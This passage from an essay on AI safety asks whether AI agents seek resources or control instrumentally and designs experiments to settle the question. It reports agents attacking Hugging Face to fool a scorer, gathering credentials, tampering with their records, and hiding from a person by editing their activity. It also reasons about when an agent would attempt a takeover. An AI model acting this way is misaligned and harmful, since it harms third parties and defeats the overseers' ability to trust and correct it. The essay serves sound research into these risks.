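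All three confounders could also apply here. The agents' job was to break into computers, so the instructions left some doubt about where to stop. A model playing a hacker may do what hackers do in stories. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. But the maintainer and Hugging Face were real, and an agent that attacks a company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise is still dangerous, although the remedy might be different.

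### Control or task success

Stokel-Walker's Scientific American article on the AISI incident, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes two researchers who read the incident in opposite ways. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees an old problem, in which a system finds an unexpected way to do what it was told, and she worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, is struck that agents kept choosing unauthorized routes when those routes looked useful. He points out that several companies have the same problem despite having a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to fix it.

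Mitchell and Hobbhahn disagree less about what the agents wanted than about how much it matters. Both of their descriptions fit an agent trying to complete its task. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to solve the exercise, and METR traced the Hugging Face attack to the agents' efforts to get a passing score. Neither reported an agent that wanted control for its own sake.

This is consistent with the pessimistic view. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot also cares only about its task, yet it robs banks. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents with no apparent interest in power collected credentials, access and computing resources because they thought these would help them pass. This was instrumental acquisition at others' expense, on a much larger scale than in hide-and-seek. LeCun's expectation that designers would build in enough restraint did not hold in these tests,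 although the designers had removed some of the restraints themselves.

The skeptic can answer that such behavior should end with the task. The records from Hugging Face are consistent with this but don't prove it. Activity dropped sharply on July 12, when the attack had turned up little of use against the scorer, but many of the agents' runs also ended that day. A usefulness test, such as telling the agents that Hugging Face held nothing of value and letting them continue, would have shown whether activity dropped because the attack wasn't useful or because the runs ended.

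A researcher who removes the benefit of acquiring something has to make sure that the agent knows the benefit is gone. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the answers their tasks called for, but they thought the scorer would check how they got them. METR understands that OpenAI had never put this check in place, so the answers would have passed. Most of what the agents went on to take was useless to them, but they took it because they thought it would help.

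Neither self-preservation nor score-seeking explains some of the agents' behavior. METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Other agents agreed after heavy pressure. An agent with the survival instinct that Masumori and Ikegami describe would presumably have refused. Nobody had assigned these agents to a group, but they seem to have adopted the group's success as a goal.

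Evading human control is a further step. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* relays Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in that incident, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to avoid human control. The agents that tampered with their own records were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and in the cases METR examined, they never gave hiding from people as their reason. The agent in the AISI exercise came closer to evading human control because it hid from a person, though apparently in order to finish the exercise. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

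Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. How serious a warning it was depends partly on whether one of the OpenAI agents would have resisted being switched off if that would have prevented it from getting a good score, a question raised in Astral Codex Ten. Russell's coffee robot illustrates the same problem, with fetching coffee as the goal instead of doing well on a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behavior. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, two months before the attack. If any of those agents scored better as a result, training would have rewarded them for using the boards.

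## Observations that would settle the question

Most results so far fit what both pessimists and skeptics expected, so they can't show which side is right. An observation is decisive only if the two sides predict different results and commit to their predictions before anyone sees the outcome.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort the levels of their keys maze by a similar rule. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that values keys for their own sake should play it differently from one that values only chests. Where keys are scarce, the two agents behave much alike, because the first picks up keys slightly too early but still opens chests. It makes long detours and reaches the chests late when keys are plentiful. In the wider dispute, hide-and-seek is like a level with scarce keys, because both sides expect the hiders to lock the ramps. In the earlier calculation, this kind of result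 raised a reader's probability from 0.30 to only 0.32. A result to which pessimists gave a probability of 0.9 and skeptics 0.1 would raise it to 0.79.

Committing beforehand also protects against circular analysis, a mistake described in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies what makes language models act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message from a manager. The researchers' first tests typically produced no such behavior, so they changed the tests until some appeared. They think this practice is common in the field, and it can make an effect appear where none exists.

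Suppose a model takes extra access in 5% of runs, whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. A researcher tries 20 wordings of a threat, with 20 runs each, and keeps the one with the highest rate of taking access. About four times in five, the chosen wording will have a rate of 15% or more by chance. The researcher then deletes the threat, runs the test again and gets about 5%. The threat seems to have tripled the rate, although it had no effect. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their changes on randomly chosen models and conditions, and registered their research questions in advance.

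### Removing the benefit

A usefulness test alone doesn't clearly separate the two sides, because Omohundro's chess robot would stop collecting money once money no longer helped, and so would an agent that is acquisitive only where its task rewards acquisition. The experimenter should therefore also vary whether the agent has met the resource before. For instance, trained hiders that have only ever locked ramps could play in a world with a plank that seekers can climb.

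| Resource | Pessimist expects the agent to | Skeptic expects the agent to |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and useful | Take it | Take it |
| Familiar but useless | Leave it | Often take it anyway |
| New and useful | Take it | Ignore it |
| New and useless | Leave it | Ignore it |

The two middle rows are decisive. A pessimist like Taylor, who expects AI to want power out of habit, would predict a different result for the useless resources than some other pessimists would. Pessimists therefore have to say which kind of acquisitiveness they mean before the test starts.

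For language-model agents, the skeptic's argument relies on norms rather than narrowness, so the test should involve something the rules forbid. Pessimists should predict that agents break the rule more often when doing so helps, while skeptics should predict the same low rate either way, because they attribute any violations to confusion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared a useful shortcut with a useless one only where the rules permitted both. Adding a forbidden, useless shortcut would complete the comparison, but an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 0.5% would require about 850 runs of each version.

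Another result suggests that usefulness may matter less than it did in their benchmark. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its apparent purpose, and this had only a small effect on how often models took it. They see this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the behavior, but they often signaled the difference subtly and don't know whether the models noticed it.

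The other result comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B found its way around gridworlds written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. Most of its key collecting therefore depended on the key being useful, but some did not. To estimate how much did not, we would also need to know how often the model's ordinary route crossed the key's square by chance.

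Even a clean result from a toy environment would not show how common useful resources are in real work, or how far an agent would go to get them.

### The same world with stronger agents

If acquisitiveness grows with capability, more capable agents should take more of the spare credits and passwords within reach when given the same job in the same environment. In separate runs, the experimenter would tell each agent to take them to test whether it can, because a weak model that takes nothing may have failed to find anything.

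Pessimists should predict that unprompted taking rises with capability, even among agents that are all able to take. Skeptics should predict that it stays flat or falls, since a more capable agent needs less help and understands the rules better. Moves from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% both add four percentage points, but the first is a fivefold increase. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Measured in odds, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%.

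Their study is the closest to this design so far. It covers 23 models in four groups of rising capability, 11 environments and 628,653 samples. Six of the 12 factors they varied were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent calculating how to achieve its goals, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. Strategic factors accounted for about half of what the researchers could explain, and that share did not clearly rise or fall with capability.

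Sensitivity to goal conflict showed the clearest upward trend, which seems to favor pessimists. But the effect was especially large in recent Claude models and in one scenario, where the test counted failing to send an urgent email the user had asked for as unsanctioned behavior. The models had often just asked the user to clarify, and the researchers think the reason may well have been benign.

These scenarios mostly concern suppressing information and ignoring instructions, so settling the question would still require a version about resources. Stronger models may also be better at recognizing tests. Among the models whose reasoning the team could consistently read, the most recent Claude models mentioned being tested most often. A flat or falling rate of acquisitive behavior could therefore mean that stronger models are less acquisitive or that they are better at recognizing the experiment.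 Using one family of models, trained the same way at several sizes, would remove some of the other differences between models, but not the difference in how well they recognize tests.

### With and without human text

Testing whether models copy acquisitiveness from people requires two groups of agents. One would learn from reward alone, across a huge range of generated worlds like those of XLand. The other would train in the same worlds but start from a network already trained on human writing. Both would then enter unfamiliar worlds containing far more wood, fuel and tools than any task needs, and the experimenter would count the surplus each agent takes. The experimenter should pair agents that complete their tasks equally well, so that differences in skill don't determine the result.

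A pessimist who thinks optimization is enough to make agents acquisitive should expect the agents trained without text to stockpile whatever might be useful later, even in worlds where nobody rewarded stockpiling. A skeptic should expect them to take only what their training rewarded, and the agents trained on text to take even less, because they have read about sharing and obeying rules. A third possibility is that only the agents trained on text hoard. Optimization alone would then not be the cause, but the systems people use would still be acquisitive, because they are trained on text too.

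*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Barnett and his coauthors look at misbehavior that others cite as a sign of alien motives in chatbots, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, and find all of it distinctly human. If they are right, much of it should be missing from agents that were never trained on text.

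Arghal and colleagues make a similar conjecture on a smaller scale, that their model went after useless keys because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An easy first test would be to call the key a pebble, keep the rules the same, and see whether the 17% figure falls.

The full experiment would still treat human text as a single factor, although it contains both ambition and restraint. Separating their effects would require training further groups on filtered text. Agents trained without text may also remain so much less capable than language models that few well-matched pairs exist.

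### Through training, in several families

The OLMo-3 results followed one family of models through one kind of training, and the models only described what they would do. In a stronger study, several developers would save copies of their models throughout training. Testers would run every copy on the same computer tasks and record any access it took beyond what the task required. The developers would also train two branches of each family, one on sums and short programs, where extra access can't raise the score, and the other on long computer tasks, where it can.

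Pessimists should predict that acquisitiveness will rise in the second branch of nearly every family and spread to tasks where nobody is scoring the agent. If skeptics are right, any rise should stay within the tasks that rewarded it, and the branch trained on arithmetic should show no rise.

Testing several model families is necessary because a trend in one may not hold for language models in general. When Järviniemi and colleagues added irrelevant material to their scenarios, unsanctioned behavior went up in Anthropic's models, went down in Meta's, and hardly changed in Google's, while the results for OpenAI's were mixed.

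Even so, five families would not be five independent cases, because developers borrow one another's data and methods. Developers also train models to succeed and to behave safely at the same time, and the safety training could hide an upward pressure without removing it. Only a branch without the safety training would show that pressure, and developers may be reluctant to build one.

### Long deployments and the meaning of zero

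Azarm and colleagues suggest that their ten-task runs may be too short for acquisitive behavior to develop, and call for tests lasting days or weeks. An agent that administers a computer for a month has time to collect access and find uses for it. The operators would define in advance what counts as taking too much, then log every task, including the uneventful ones that collections of striking cases leave out. Pessimists should predict that the rate of such incidents per task rises over the weeks and that agents keep access they no longer need. Skeptics should predict that the rate stays steady and that agents give access back, or at least don't seek more.

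If such a deployment recorded no events at all, skeptics would be tempted to declare victory. How much they could claim depends on how many independent chances the agent had to misbehave. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent tasks without an event is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

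The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. With 400 clean tasks, the bound is about 3/400, or 0.75%.

But suppose the 400 tasks came from 40 conversations of ten tasks each, and an agent that starts taking things continues until the conversation ends. Tasks in the same conversation then fail together, so the experiment contains only 40 independent trials.

| | Tasks fail independently | Tasks in a conversation fail together |
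|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 400 | 40 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| Bad tasks the bound allows in a million | 7,500 | 75,000 |

Both figures are upper bounds, and the true number could be zero. But a company about to give the system a million tasks could not rule out thousands of cases of surplus access, or tens of thousands in the clustered case. The clustered figure assumes that every task in a bad conversation goes wrong. If only one task in ten did, there could still be 7,500 bad conversations, but they would contain only 7,500 bad tasks in total. To lower the bound to ten bad tasks in a million, the testers would need about 300,000 independent tasks without a case of surplus access.

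The example is close to a real case. Grok 4 Fast's clean record in *SysAdmin* came from 40 conversations, each of which covered ten tasks and kept its full history. The tasks and their order never changed, so even the higher bound doesn't apply to an eleventh kind of task. The count could also be slightly low, because human reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed across all models, and the researchers had tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator rights where using them was standard practice.

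Finding zero cases in a small sample can also make results look more contradictory than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, but had a rate of about 1% in *SysAdmin*. Even if all 168 runs were independent, the upper confidence bound on the *Instrumental Choices* rate would be 1.8%, so the two results are compatible.

### Looking inside the network

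In all five designs, researchers infer an agent's reasons from its behavior. Reading its goals from the network itself would be a more direct check, and Arghal and colleagues tried something close to this. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The team trained small separate networks, called probes, to decode from these numbers the information the model had encoded about the grid.

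The better of two types of probe correctly identified what was in about 70% of the squares. The resulting map placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but was vague about the walls. Another probe, used to predict the model's coming moves, got the next move right 66% of the time with activations from after the model had reasoned about the grid, compared with 25% for guessing. With activations from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

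On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model was often pursuing its goal with a poor idea of where things were. Some of those matches must be luck, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

The method can't currently distinguish instrumental from intrinsic acquisition. The map probes could label a square only as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, not as a key or a door. Adding those labels would not be enough, because an agent fetching a key to open a door and an agent fetching the key for its own sake could have the same map and make the same first moves. They differ in whether the move toward the key depends on the door.

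Researchers could test that dependence. They could place the model in front of a locked door, then alter its activations so that it registered an open path. If it pursued the key only to open the door, it should stop pursuing it. If it carried on, the collecting would not depend on that use. A probe for doors would also help with ordinary usefulness tests, by showing whether an agent that takes a useless key has registered that the door is gone.

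Altering the activations is the difficult part. Arghal and colleagues tried replacing some of them with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choice of action only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points where the map probes read them, had no effect. The probes therefore found information in the network but did not show that the model acted on it. Even a clear reading of what a network values would not necessarily predict what it does, as the disagreement between the actor and critic in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent showed.

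### If taking control pays only for the strong

All these designs test agents that exist now, or soon will. A pessimist can object that such agents have little to gain from seizing control because they would probably fail. Tarsney's result supports this, since it makes the thesis most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Suppose an agent would gain $G$ by succeeding and lose $L$ by failing, and that it succeeds with probability $q$. Trying is worthwhile only if

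$$qG>(1-q)L,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If an agent that wants control values success at 10 and failure at −90, perhaps because people would retrain it, it should not try to take control until its chance of success passes 90%. Below that, it behaves like an agent with no interest in control. A hundred tests in which the agent has a 50% chance of success and doesn't try would be equally probable whether or not it wants control, so they would not change the odds between the two hypotheses.

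This protects the thesis from reassuring results so well that critics doubt it can be tested. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to resist us, and "after", when it would succeed. Barnett and colleagues, from the AI company Mechanize, reply that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also doubt that there is a sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can see problems and correct them.

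If a theory is hard to test, we should be less confident in it, though it may still be true and the danger may appear only past some threshold. Pessimists who dismiss a low rate of acquisitiveness in today's agents because of that possible threshold can't also treat the hiders' control of the ramps as strong evidence about a takeover.

The best reply open to pessimists is to name intermediate signs in advance. The inequality helps here, because it gives a different threshold for each thing an agent might take. Keeping a spare password might be worth 1 and cost 0.25 if someone noticed, so it pays as soon as the chance of success passes 20%. An agent that reasons this way should take small things long before it attempts anything large. Pessimists could commit to signs such as these:

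- Agents take cheap, useful surplus where the risk is low, and leave it where it has no use.
- They take more when they have good reason to think nobody is checking.
- As their chance of success improves, they take larger things.
- They go after kinds of resource that their training never rewarded.

I think this reply succeeds if pessimists attach a rate and a class of models to each sign, and say what result would make them give up their view. The risk for them is that some of the signs may not appear. Evidence for the second is weak so far. Järviniemi and colleagues found that telling models people would review their actions had no consistent effect, and monitoring didn't lower the rate in *Instrumental Choices* either. Pessimists could reasonably answer that a model may assume it is always being observed during a test, but they would then need to describe a test that avoids this problem.

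The attack on Hugging Face shows why an observation has to be specific to settle the question. Pessimists can liken the attack to the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and Barnett and colleagues had already listed reward hacking, which means getting a good score by illegitimate means, among the most plausible risks from AI. Both sides can therefore say they expected something like this attack.

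Skeptics should make predictions as well. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers make AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and patching them, and they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. If so, surplus taking should fall from one generation of models to the next once developers know about it. If it kept rising through several rounds of patches, on tests that both sides had accepted, this form of skepticism would be hard to defend.

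No list of signs can catch an agent that passes up even small gains to be trusted with larger ones later. But part of the threshold is opportunity rather than ability, and opportunity is easy to provide in a toy environment. Researchers could build a small, sealed world in which a present-day agent could easily gain complete control, give it many different goals in turn, and see how often it takes control when the goal doesn't require it. Pessimists should expect it to do so for most goals, and skeptics for few. If it rarely took control, that would still be weak evidence about a much more capable agent, but pessimists could no longer explain the result by saying that the agent had no realistic chance to do so.
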